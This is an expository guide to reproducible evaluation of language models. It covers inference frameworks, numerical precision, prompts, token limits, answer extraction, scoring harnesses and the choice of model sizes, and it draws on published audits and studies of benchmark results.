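A tester can check a framework in six steps:

1. Print the sequence of token numbers that reaches the model for a few prompts in each framework, and make the sequences match. Comparing the prompts as text may not reveal an extra start token.
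2. Set every generation setting explicitly, including the repetition penalty, the token limit and the rules for stopping, and confirm in the logs that the framework used them.
3. Record the exact versions of the framework, the model file and the GPU software, along with the precision, the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. A container, which packages the software so that others can run the same versions, makes this easier.
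4. Run a random subset of the items in a second framework, preferably transformers if the main one is built for speed.
5. Compare the two sets of answers item by item, counting how many answers changed, how many went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right.
6. Report the rate of changed answers alongside both scores.

Step 5 helps distinguish a bad setting from numerical drift. Suppose a tester runs 200 items in two frameworks and 20 verdicts change. If 11 answers go from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right, drift is a plausible explanation. If 18 go from right to wrong and only 2 the other way, the second framework probably has an unsuitable setting. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 runs. The tester should then check the tokens and settings again before running the whole benchmark.

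Step 6 matters because many answers can change while the score stays stable, as can also happen across repeated sampled runs. Publishing the model's answer to each item lets others compare the answers themselves.

A subset of 200 items will miss small effects. If one answer in 20 changes, the estimated rate of change has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But the subset is large enough to reveal a default setting that lowers the score by 8 points, and running it takes a fraction of the time of a second full run.

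### Deterministic modes and higher precision

Some frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which performs calculations in a fixed order and can make repeated runs identical on the same hardware and software. These modes are often slower, and they do not make different set-ups produce the same output. Zhu and colleagues point out that GPUs of different makes or generations have different instructions and add numbers in different ways. Du and colleagues found that PyTorch's deterministic settings had no effect on the differences between BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs were identical within each format, but TinyLlama gave identical text in both formats only 41 per cent of the time on the school mathematics problems.

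Higher precision reduces the rounding error itself. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, changing the hardware or the batch size altered the text of the model's answers to almost every MATH500 problem. With FP32, the answers changed on only a few per cent of the problems (the paper gives both 2.2 and 5.8 per cent), and usually much later in the text. Zhu and colleagues found that FP32 reduced the share of changed answers on the medical, legal and financial problems to 0.01 per cent or less.

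Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation, which uses 34 per cent less memory than ordinary FP32. But when Zhu and colleagues sent many requests to models running with LayerCast, each token took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long as in BF16.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, HEAL, approximates FP32 with pairs of 16-bit numbers. It increased the time per token by 70 to 120 per cent, and at most 0.1 per cent of the answers still changed. The extra time could be worthwhile for a benchmark run that others need to reproduce, but a hospital may not want to pay for roughly twice the computing time in daily use.

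Running a framework in FP32 makes its output more consistent, but it cannot correct an extra start token or an unwanted repetition penalty. Testers should therefore align the tokens and settings first, and use FP32 mainly when they need exact repeatability or want to check whether rounding explains the remaining differences.

### Hosted services

These checks are much harder when a company hosts the model and the tester can reach it only over the internet. The provider may not disclose the framework, the precision or the GPU, and may change them without notice. The batch size also depends on how many other customers are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines, which argues that these changes in load are the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines published code that makes each calculation give the same result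 at any batch size, but only the provider can install it.

A tester can still record the provider, the exact model name, the date and every setting in the request. Some providers also return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration that produced an answer. Repeating a fixed set of questions on several days shows how much the answers vary, but not whether server load, new software or a new version of the model caused the changes. Pape and colleagues recommend treating such results as specific to the time of the test.

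Routers add another source of variation because they forward each request to one of several providers, which may run the model in different frameworks. Where the router allows it, the tester should choose one provider and turn off automatic switching to others. Otherwise, the tester should record which provider answered each question. If the model's weights are public, the tester can also run a subset of the questions locally and compare the answers.

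### How rarely papers name the framework

Readers often cannot tell which inference framework produced a published result. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a language model to identify 9,018 papers whose researchers ran text models with public weights. Three-quarters of these papers linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that did not, only 820 (36 per cent) named the framework in the text.

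Of the 6,098 links to GitHub repositories, 460 led to one that was deleted, empty or without source code, and only 180 of the papers with these links named the framework. Including papers without a link, 1,717 papers, or 19 per cent of the total, had neither a named framework nor available code.

Another 1,778 repositories contained code but no list of required software, while 3,860 included such a list or an equivalent file. Even these 3,860 may not allow an exact rerun, because the list can omit version numbers and need not record which default settings were active. The survey did not inspect the 663 links to other sites, and it used a language model to classify the papers, with people checking only a random sample. It also does not report how many of the papers with working code named the framework in their text, so it gives no overall rate of disclosure.

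## Fixing prompts, token limits and answer scoring

Even with the inference framework fixed, a score can have little to do with what the model knows. When Berriche and colleagues ran the released script of the benchmark CyberMetric, Foundation-Sec, a computer security model, scored 1.0 per cent. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model had returned an empty response to 490 of the 500 questions. After the researchers corrected the prompt and standardised the other settings, it scored 85.2 per cent.

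The evaluation harness counted each empty response as a wrong answer, so a formatting failure and a gap in the model's knowledge have the same effect on the score. Only the raw output shows which one occurred.

### Changing one setting at a time

Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. For each one, they compared the documentation with the released code and reconstructed the original procedure as closely as they could. They then changed one setting at a time, where possible, and measured how much the score changed.

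When a setting affected only how the harness read, scored or averaged answers, they applied the new rule to stored answers, so the whole difference comes from the rule. Changing the prompt, the decoding or the token limit requires new answers. When they could not isolate a setting, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. This is weaker evidence, because the affected model might have done worse anyway.

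Each of the eight benchmarks was checked for 15 kinds of failure, including narrow coverage and wrong labels. Of the 120 combinations of benchmark and failure type, 34 showed a failure, and every benchmark had at least two.

### Answers that are cut off

RedSage-Bench's script stops generating text at the first newline. This works for a model that begins with the letter of its answer, but Qwen3.6 begins with its reasoning. It produced a newline before any answer, so the harness received empty text and the model scored 0.0 per cent. When the researchers removed the stop rule and let the model finish, it scored 85.9 per cent. In one example, they describe the stop rule as the only difference between the runs, but their list of changes includes raising the token limit from 100 to 2,048, so some of the 85.9 points may come from the higher limit.

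SecEval's script allows five tokens per answer, which is enough for a few letters. But the Microsoft service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The harness stored the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to match the correct answers, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 per cent. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4 per cent.

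Scores near zero at least look suspicious. A limit that cuts off only some answers is harder to notice. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the token limit:

| Token limit | Answers cut off (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 99.1 | 4.85 |
| 256 | 59.2 | 51.55 |
| 512 | 3.0 | 92.04 |
| 1,024 | 0.2 | 93.18 |

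Someone who saw only the 51.55 per cent might conclude that the model was mediocre at mathematics.

A tight token limit can also make a model look worse than it is, especially on unfamiliar material. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on familiar logical operators and invented ones. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o got 98 per cent right for the familiar "exclusive or" and 44 per cent for the invented operator ZENT. The model wrote longer answers about ZENT, and the limit cut them off. In the paper's main results, it scored 98 per cent for "exclusive or" and 100 per cent for ZENT. A medical benchmark could produce the same false gap between common and rare diseases.

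Input limits cause similar problems. Evertz, Risse and colleagues, in *Chasing Shadows*, found that about 49 per cent of vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens, so a model limited to 512 tokens would miss part of their code. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, found that their own harness shortened long prompts by cutting off the end, which contained the question. Fixing this and seven other errors moved individual scores by up to 51 points.

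### Prompts that produce unusable answers

Foundation-Sec's empty responses came from one line in CyberMetric's prompt. The line specified the reply format as "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 of the 500 questions. Primus-Merged, another security model, often continued the instructions instead of answering.

The CyberMetric paper specifies sampling at a temperature of 1, but its script sets no decoding options and in practice decodes greedily. Primus-Merged scored 17.2 per cent with greedy decoding and 57.2 per cent with the documented sampling, and its result changed between correct and incorrect on 274 of the 500 questions. One other model gained 11.4 points, and the remaining eight changed by 3 points or less.

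With a corrected prompt and the other settings standardised, Primus-Merged scored 86.0 per cent under greedy decoding, so it does not need sampling. Sampling seems to have helped mainly because it sometimes kept the model from continuing the instructions. A tester who changed only the decoding would have recovered 40 points but missed almost 30 more.

Some prompt failures are harder to tell apart from a lack of knowledge. SecEval asks models to select the correct answers, and 927 of its questions have more than one correct answer. Eight models gave only one letter for 10.1 to 33.0 per cent of these questions and got no credit, even if that letter was right. Some of the questions are worded as if they had only one answer, but a model may also have failed to recognise another correct answer.

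No single prompt suits every task. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others.

### Finding the answer in the text

RedSage-Bench's code applies three scoring rules to the same output, and its developers did not say which was official. Primus-Merged scored 0.3 per cent when the whole output had to match the reference label and 80.0 per cent when the output only had to begin with it. The model usually gave the right letter first and then kept writing.

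A more permissive extraction rule can also misread answers. On SECURE, Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before answering, and the rule took the first letter, the A at the top of the list, as its answer. Berriche and colleagues had to reconstruct this rule because SECURE's developers had not released one. Even when the answers are plain numbers, simple rules can produce very different scores. Verma applied three such rules to one stored set of mathematics answers and got scores from 54.59 to 90.37 per cent.

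Extraction failures affect some models far more than others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed to extract 47.4 per cent of answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, but only 1.3 per cent from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) found that pattern matching could change the ranking of models, largely because Gemma followed formatting conventions more strictly. Yet Gemma-4 had some of the worst formatting failures in the security audit, so readable answers on one benchmark do not guarantee readable answers on another.

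Formatting errors can lower the scores of leading models too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which uses problems from a linguistics olympiad, repairing superficial formatting errors raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Runs that were already well formatted kept the same score.

Repairs can also make a benchmark easier or inflate its scores. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, had rejected some answers because their wording differed from the reference label. Its developers added a list of options to those questions, and every model's score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. They could not tell how much of the rise came from removing the wording penalty and how much from letting models choose from a list, which is easier. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) scores each output by both its first and its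 last matching answer, then reports whichever rule gives the higher accuracy on each dataset. This allows for different styles of answer, but choosing the rule after seeing the scores can only raise the reported accuracy.

### Answers left out of the denominator

After extraction, the harness has to decide what to do with outputs that contain no readable answer. If a model gives v readable answers to n questions and c of them are right, the harness can report c/v or c/n. The two are related by the share of answers that are readable:

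c/n = (c/v) × (v/n)

In one CTI-Bench task, models identify the type of weakness behind a software flaw. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. CTI-Bench's code drops unreadable answers, so it reported an accuracy of 100.0 per cent. Accuracy across all 1,000 questions was 0.2 per cent.

Neither figure is a good estimate of Gemma-4's knowledge. The model scored 70.9 per cent with standardised settings. The table compares the scores from both scoring methods with the standardised score for five results from the audit. SECURE's task here consists of multiple-choice questions about types of software weakness.

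| Model and task | Readable (%) | Right, of readable (%) | Right, of all (%) | Standardised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench weakness types | 0.2 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 70.9 |
| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE weakness questions | 9.4 | 100.0 | 9.4 | 94.1 |
| Llama-3.3, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 37 | 66.1 | 24.7 | 65.6 |
| Foundation-Sec, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 84 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 56.4 |
| Primus-Merged, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 1 | 17.6 | 0.2 | 45.0 |

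In all five cases, accuracy on the readable answers was closer to the standardised score, and for Llama-3.3 it was almost the same. This is an argument for dropping unreadable answers, but relying on it is risky. The readable answers may be to the easiest questions, and a model that responds only when its confidence is high would get an undeservedly high score. Dropping answers also means different models are scored on different questions.

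The safer policy is to count unreadable answers as wrong and report how many there were. If there were many, the tester should find the cause and rerun the model before drawing conclusions about its knowledge.

Excluding answers can affect a comparison even when most outputs are readable. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests models on assessing bias in clinical trials. It retries malformed responses and excludes any that still fail, which left 626 trials for GPT 5.1 and 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the missing 72 trials were unusually complicated, Gemini had an easier test. Scoring both models only on trials with usable responses from both would remove this difference.

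Changing the answer format may reduce the number of unreadable answers, but the best format can vary by dataset. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), asking a Llama model for short codes instead of full labels raised the rate of invalid responses from 8.16 to 13.97 per cent on one dataset but lowered it from 8.25 to 6.52 per cent on another.

### Option probabilities and generated answers

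For multiple-choice questions, a harness can choose the answer from the model's probabilities, so the model writes no text and there is nothing to extract. It gives the model the question, looks up the probability of each option as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable option as the answer.

On RedSage-Bench, the ranking of Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 depends on the scoring method. Gemma-4 scored higher by option probabilities (86.6 per cent against 59.2 per cent), but Qwen3.6 scored higher by generated text (85.9 per cent against 45.7 per cent).

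The two gaps probably have different causes. With standardised prompts and extraction, Gemma-4's generated answers scored about 87 per cent, nearly the same as its probability score, so its low score for generated answers seems to have been a formatting problem. Qwen3.6 also scored about 87 per cent, still far above its probability score. It normally reasons before it answers, which probability scoring does not allow. For a product in which the model writes its answers, generated text is the more relevant test. Probability scoring is also often unavailable for hosted models, and the services that ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not provide the necessary figures.

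### Three packages, one model

Even two evaluation harnesses that both use option probabilities can measure different things. Li and colleagues used three popular harnesses to run Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each run used greedy decoding, 300 questions and no worked examples in the prompt. The model scored 46.0 per cent in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7 in HELM and 67.7 in Inspect AI, a range of 21.7 points.

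The packages compared different pieces of text. lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. HELM combined the question and the answers and ranked the results. Inspect AI listed the options in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

Scoring options by the probability of their full text rather than their letter can easily change the chosen answer. Suppose the options for a pharmacy question include "Yes" and "Yes, unless the patient has kidney disease", and the longer one is right. A long text usually has a lower probability than a short one because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. Comparing letters removes this disadvantage, but it requires the model to connect each letter with its option.

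Each package also drew its own sample of questions, and Li and colleagues did not force the samples to be the same. This is unlikely to explain much of the range, since scores on two independent samples of 300 questions would typically differ by only about 4 points. The prompts and chat formatting differed too, and separating these effects would require editing the packages. Someone trying to reproduce a score needs to know the package, its version and the exact variant of the task, in addition to a description such as "TruthfulQA, greedy, no examples".

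### Rankings after standardisation

Berriche and colleagues reran all ten models with standardised prompts, decoding, extraction and scoring. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Across all models and benchmarks, 35 of the 80 positions changed by at least three places. Gemma-4 rose seven places on both SecEval and AthenaBench.

The change was greatest on MMLU-CS, where the original and standardised rankings had a correlation of −0.47. All four security models fell by three to seven places, so someone choosing a specialised model from the original ranking could have been badly misled. The original scores here came from generated text, although the benchmark's official method uses option probabilities. Ranking the eight open-weight models by the official method also gives a negative correlation with their standardised ranking, of about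 −0.6.

Resampling the questions rarely reversed the direction of the large changes in rank. But the researchers did not repeat the runs, and a small difference in scores can move a model several places. On SecBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 had standardised scores of 89.7, 89.1 and 87.7 per cent, too close to establish their order. SecBench's developers had also released no prompt, script or extraction rule, so even the "original" ranking depended on the auditors' choices.

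The standardised ranking is not the one true ranking either. The researchers identify four choices that others could reasonably make differently:

- They used GPT-5.4 to find and mark the answers, although it was also one of the models under test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the other nine models' answers again and gave the same verdict 99.6 per cent of the time.
- They counted unreadable answers as wrong.
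- They gave no credit for naming a hacker group related to the right one. CTI-Bench's more generous rule would raise Qwen3.6 from 32 to 62 per cent on the original answers.
- They scored generated text and not option probabilities.

The right extraction rule can depend on how people will use the model. Lenient extraction makes sense if an analyst will read the answers, but if a program will read only the last line, a strict rule gives a better estimate of how often the system will work.

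The audit's most striking numbers are maximums, and the results for the newline rule, the five-token limit and the 40-point decoding difference each come from one model out of ten. Among the models whose scores depended on the extraction rule, the largest difference was 79.7 points, but the median was 1.3. Switching between probabilities and generated text changed one model's score by 40.9 points, but the median change was 2.8. Most models on most benchmarks will not gain 80 points from a better harness, but a tester cannot know in advance which ones will.

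### Checks before publishing a score

The easiest check is to read the raw outputs. If a fault affects one in ten of a model's answers, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. The tester should draw a sample for every model, since a prompt that works for most models may fail for one. Printing the full prompt for the longest questions also helps to check that nothing is missing.

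For each model, the tester should report the share of unreadable answers, the share that reached the token limit and the number of failed requests. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate set of questions until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops rising. The harness should repeat failed requests and separately report any that keep failing. It should never pass a failed request to the extraction rule.

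Storing every raw output lets others apply a new extraction rule, denominator or scoring rule without rerunning the model. Stored outputs can't show what the model would have written with a different prompt or a higher token limit, so the tester should settle both in a small pilot.

Finally, benchmark developers should release the exact code that produced their scores. Berriche and colleagues checked the documentation of each of the eight benchmarks for nine settings. Of these 72 settings, 36 were undefined and 8 conflicted with the released files, so 44 could not be reproduced from the documentation alone. None of the eight benchmarks documented its stop sequences, the setting that caused Qwen3.6 to score zero. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026 and said that consistent practices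 were only beginning to emerge.

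## Choosing which models and model sizes to test

Even with a sound evaluation harness, a tester can draw the wrong conclusion by testing the wrong set of models. Benchmark papers commonly try to answer one of three questions, and each needs different models:

- **Which of these models is best?** The tester needs the models that a user could actually adopt, run as the user would run them. A small, outdated model adds nothing.
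- **How does performance change with size?** The tester needs models that differ in size and as little else as possible.
- **How hard is the domain for language models in general?** The tester needs the strongest current models from several developers. Low scores from small models are weak evidence that a domain is hard, because larger ones may find the same tasks easy.

### Why size is hard to isolate

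A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Models of different sizes often differ in other ways too. Suppose a tester runs two models from an older family and two from a newer one:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Older family, small | 2 | 40 |
| Older family, large | 8 | 44 |
| Newer family, small | 32 | 68 |
| Newer family, large | 128 | 72 |

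Within each family, a model four times as large scores 4 points higher. Across all four models, each fourfold increase seems to add almost 11 points, because the newer family is better for reasons unrelated to size. Testing the newer family's 8-billion-parameter model would show that this second estimate is too high.

Training data can affect scores more than model size does. *Information Capacity* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0 and Qwen3-8B scored 83.4 on C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, although the two models have about the same number of parameters. The larger Gemma-3-12B scored 61.1. Among these three models, those that predicted Chinese text better scored higher.

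On *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, model size and score had a correlation of 0.82 across nine open models. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, because of further training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also beat three models about twice its size. Every model with adjustable reasoning effort scored higher at higher effort settings.

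Release date is another confound, because newer models benefit from better data and training methods. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models. Size still matters independently of release date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separated the effects of scale, developer and date, and found that scaling remained the dominant source of progress among the strongest models. It excluded reasoning models, so this finding may apply less well to current models.

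### Several sizes in several families

A better design includes at least three sizes from each of several model families, preferably released at about the same time. All the models should have the same kind of training, the same reasoning mode and the same numerical precision. The tester then estimates the size trend within each family and checks whether the families agree. The test should also include the best current models to measure how hard the domain is, but the tester can rarely include them in the size trend because their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

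Testing one model family is not enough to show how size affects accuracy. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open models could follow what a character wrongly believes. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in size, yet the best model was OLMo 2 13B, which beat the 32-billion-parameter model from its own family. Someone who tested only those two would have concluded that larger models do worse.

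Extrapolating beyond the tested sizes is even riskier. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied why small models used as agents repeat an action that has just failed. A line fitted to six models suggested that the effect would disappear at 37.6 billion parameters, but refitting it with one model left out at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion. The study sensibly bases its claim about size on comparisons within model families and treats the fitted line as descriptive.

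Even comparing sizes within one model family is not a perfect experiment. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out that developers often release the weights without revealing how much data and compute they used to train each size.

### Comparing 4-bit and 16-bit models

Testers often compress large models to fit their hardware. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits per parameter, but only 16 at 4 bits. If the tester compresses only the largest model, the comparison mixes the effects of size and compression.

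For *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in both BF16 and NF4, a 4-bit format. They compared 54 pairs of scores from five benchmarks, using greedy decoding and varying the prompt and the scoring method. The median change was 1.7 points and the mean 2.6, but five pairs differed by more than 5 points.

The largest change from compression was 20.7 points, for Yi-1.5-9B on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. The 4-bit version scored 70.5 per cent and the 16-bit version 49.8, so compression can raise a score. The three models ranked in the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons, so compression is unlikely to overturn most rankings, but it could badly distort a trend across model sizes based on three or four models.

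Testing every model at the same precision removes most of this problem, though heavy compression can hurt small models more than large ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* found that heavily compressed small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. Within a family, the larger model generally withstood more compression. A size trend measured at very low precision may therefore be steeper than one measured at 16 bits.

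Someone choosing a model for a particular computer should instead compare the versions that fit in its memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits need about the same memory for their weights, so a clinic with room for either should test both at those precisions.

### When a size trend comes from formatting

Suppose a small model answers 60 of 100 items correctly but formats only half of its answers correctly. A large model answers 65 correctly and makes no formatting errors. If formatting failures are equally common among right and wrong answers, the harness gives the small model 30 points and the large one 65, a gap of 35 points even though the large model answered only 5 more items correctly.

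Adding a third model may make the false trend more convincing. A medium-sized model that knows 62 answers and formats 80 per cent of them correctly would score about 50. The scores of 30, 50 and 65 would look like steady growth in knowledge, although most of the increase comes from better instruction following.

Small models often have more trouble with formats. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), a multilingual test of following instructions, found gaps of 40 to 60 points between small and large models on rules about commas and quotation marks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studied how well models carry out long tasks, also found more format failures among smaller models. But it measured these failures separately, as a claim about model size requires, and found that they were not the main source of error.

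Large models can fail too. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters solved 77 to 85 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, but none of their output was valid JSON, a structured data format. GPT-4o solved 84.3 per cent and also produced no valid JSON. The prompt gave no guidance on the format, so these failures reflect the prompt more than model size.

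Long answers can make larger models score worse than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that larger models did worse on 7.7 per cent of the problems. The gap on those problems reached 39.9 points. Selecting problems on which large models do badly guarantees some gap, but the title's claim that brevity constraints reverse the ranking suggests that long answers caused part of it.

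### Testing weak and strong models together

When a set of models ranges from very weak to very strong, scores on almost any two tests will correlate, and a domain-specific benchmark may seem to add nothing to a general one. Statisticians call the opposite effect range restriction: the correlation falls when the models are similar in strength. These invented scores show both:

| Model | General test | Legal test |
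|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 |
| B | 45 | 42 |
| C | 60 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 70 |
| E | 82 | 78 |
| F | 84 | 66 |

Scores on the general and legal tests have a correlation of 0.97 across all six models. But a law firm would only consider D, E and F, and of these three, the model with the highest general score, F, is the worst at legal work. F scores 2 points higher than E on the general test and 12 points lower on the legal one.

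A simple model explains why this happens. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general strength and a part specific to the test. If G is the variance of general strength among the tested models and D is the variance of the specific part, equal in both tests and independent, then:

correlation = G / (G + D)

If general strength has a standard deviation of 15 points and the specific part has one of 4, the correlation is 225 / (225 + 16), or 0.93. Among models whose general strength has a standard deviation of only 3 points, with the specific part unchanged, the correlation is 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36.

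D also includes random error, so a low correlation among similar models does not prove that the domain matters. One check is to split the domain benchmark into two random halves. If model E leads on both, its advantage is more likely to be real.

Published correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models tested. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. For example, the models tested on METR's Time Horizons benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank similarly on almost any test. Model size has a similar effect. Across 4,395 open models, Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks, which fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for size.

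Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, similarly adjusted for release date, because developers of leading models mostly do not publish sizes. Across 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting on twelve benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the main factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so it is unclear how much of the common factor reflects release date. Zhu still recommends that buyers compare models released at about the same time, which is sensible because those are usually the ones they are choosing between.

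Another approach is to repeat the analysis within each period. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90 per cent of the variation in five benchmarks across 19 models. In four successive periods, using four benchmarks, the figures were 79, 92, 80 and 64 per cent. The last figure is weak evidence of growing specialisation because it comes from only four models, and with so few, unrelated scores would give about 60 per cent.

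Similar models can also swap ranks between benchmarks in the same domain. Berriche and colleagues compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of software flaws and identify attackers. The rank agreement between the benchmarks was only 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attackers, largely because they score answers differently.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests predictions about changes to companies. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but Claude Sonnet fell from second place to fifth because several models in the middle had nearly equal scores on the real changes.

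### Floor and ceiling effects

A test cannot separate models if it is too hard or too easy for all of them. On questions with four options, weak models cluster around the 25 per cent expected from guessing (a floor effect), and strong models cluster near 100 per cent (a ceiling effect). Both effects can distort the trend in scores across model sizes.

Kearns describes the relationship between size and score with a curve from educational testing:

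score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the score from guessing, n is the number of parameters, α sets how steeply the score rises, and β sets the model size at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect. The table uses c = 0.25, α = 1 and a halfway point of 30 billion parameters.

| Parameters (billions) | Expected score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 43.8 |
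| 30 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 82.7 |
| 300 | 93.2 |
| 1,000 | 97.8 |

Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters adds about 4 points, and going from 30 to 100 billion adds 20. A tester who ran only the two smallest models might conclude that size hardly matters, and one who ran only the two largest might conclude that progress had stopped, because each would see only one end of the same curve. Real models follow such a curve only loosely. In Kearns's data, it explained 12 to 52 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

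Ceiling effects are common in popular benchmarks. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often. The count depends on how saturation is defined. *The Price of Intelligence* classed one benchmark as saturated when leading models had to score within 2 points of the maximum, three when the margin was 5 points, and six when it was 10.

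*The Price of Intelligence* estimated the capability of the strongest models most precisely, because testers had run them on more benchmarks. A domain with only one benchmark lacks this advantage, so the benchmark's builder should try the items on a weak and a strong model before finalizing the set, and include enough easy and hard items to separate the models of interest. Removing every item that the best model gets right would make the set unfairly hard for that model.

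### Whether findings on small models carry over

Many experiments on prompts, decoding and software use small open models because they are cheap to run. The two main framework studies, for example, tested no models above 30 billion parameters. Recent evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to these choices.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models within a series were systematically less sensitive to prompts. *Promptception* (2025), which tested models that also read images, found that a 1-billion-parameter model was highly sensitive, but that sensitivity differed little between models with 8 billion and 38 billion parameters. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive than the medium-sized open models. *Promptception* attributes the difference to training that makes these two models follow instructions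 strictly.

Two other studies found no consistent benefit from size. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the format of questions about images. The resulting variation in accuracy fell with size for Qwen2.5-VL, from 7.1 points at 7 billion parameters to 2.6 at 32 billion, but rose for Gemma-3, from 3.9 points in a smaller model to 5.9 in the 27-billion-parameter version. *SyPS* (2026) measured how easily social cues in a prompt led models to flatter or agree with the user. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive to these cues, but sensitivity differed widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

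Li and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on the benchmark. They ran a small and a large model from two families with two prompts and two scoring methods. The table shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest score, in points.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5 7B | Qwen-2.5 32B | Yi-1.5 9B | Yi-1.5 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
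| ToxiGen | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| XSTest | 34.6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |

In both families, the larger model was much less sensitive on ToxiGen and XSTest but slightly more sensitive on TruthfulQA and BBQ. On a fifth benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, the gaps were at most 2 points for the small models and zero for the large ones.

Song and colleagues also found that larger models were not consistently more stable between sampled runs. A study of small models can therefore identify settings worth checking, but it cannot show how large their effect would be on a large model. Running a subset of the items on one strong current model, with two prompts and two decoding settings, takes little compute and gives an estimate of that effect.

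### How quickly the models go out of date

A claim about which model is best can stop being true when the next model is released, often within months. Research papers may therefore be out of date when they appear. *SafetyRepro*, for example, came out in May 2026, but its three main models date from 2024.

Claims that a benchmark is difficult hold only until a stronger model does well on it, so they need a date and the names of the models tested. Trends across model sizes within a family may remain useful for longer, although new training methods can change them. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) analyzed more than 80 models and found that how abilities group together changes with scale, but it had too few very large models to give stable results for them.

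Benchmark builders can slow this ageing by releasing a harness that makes it easy to add new models. With each update, they should also rerun one or two older open-weight models with the original settings. If those models' scores have changed by more than the usual variation between runs, something in the test has changed, and the new models' scores are not comparable with the earlier results.

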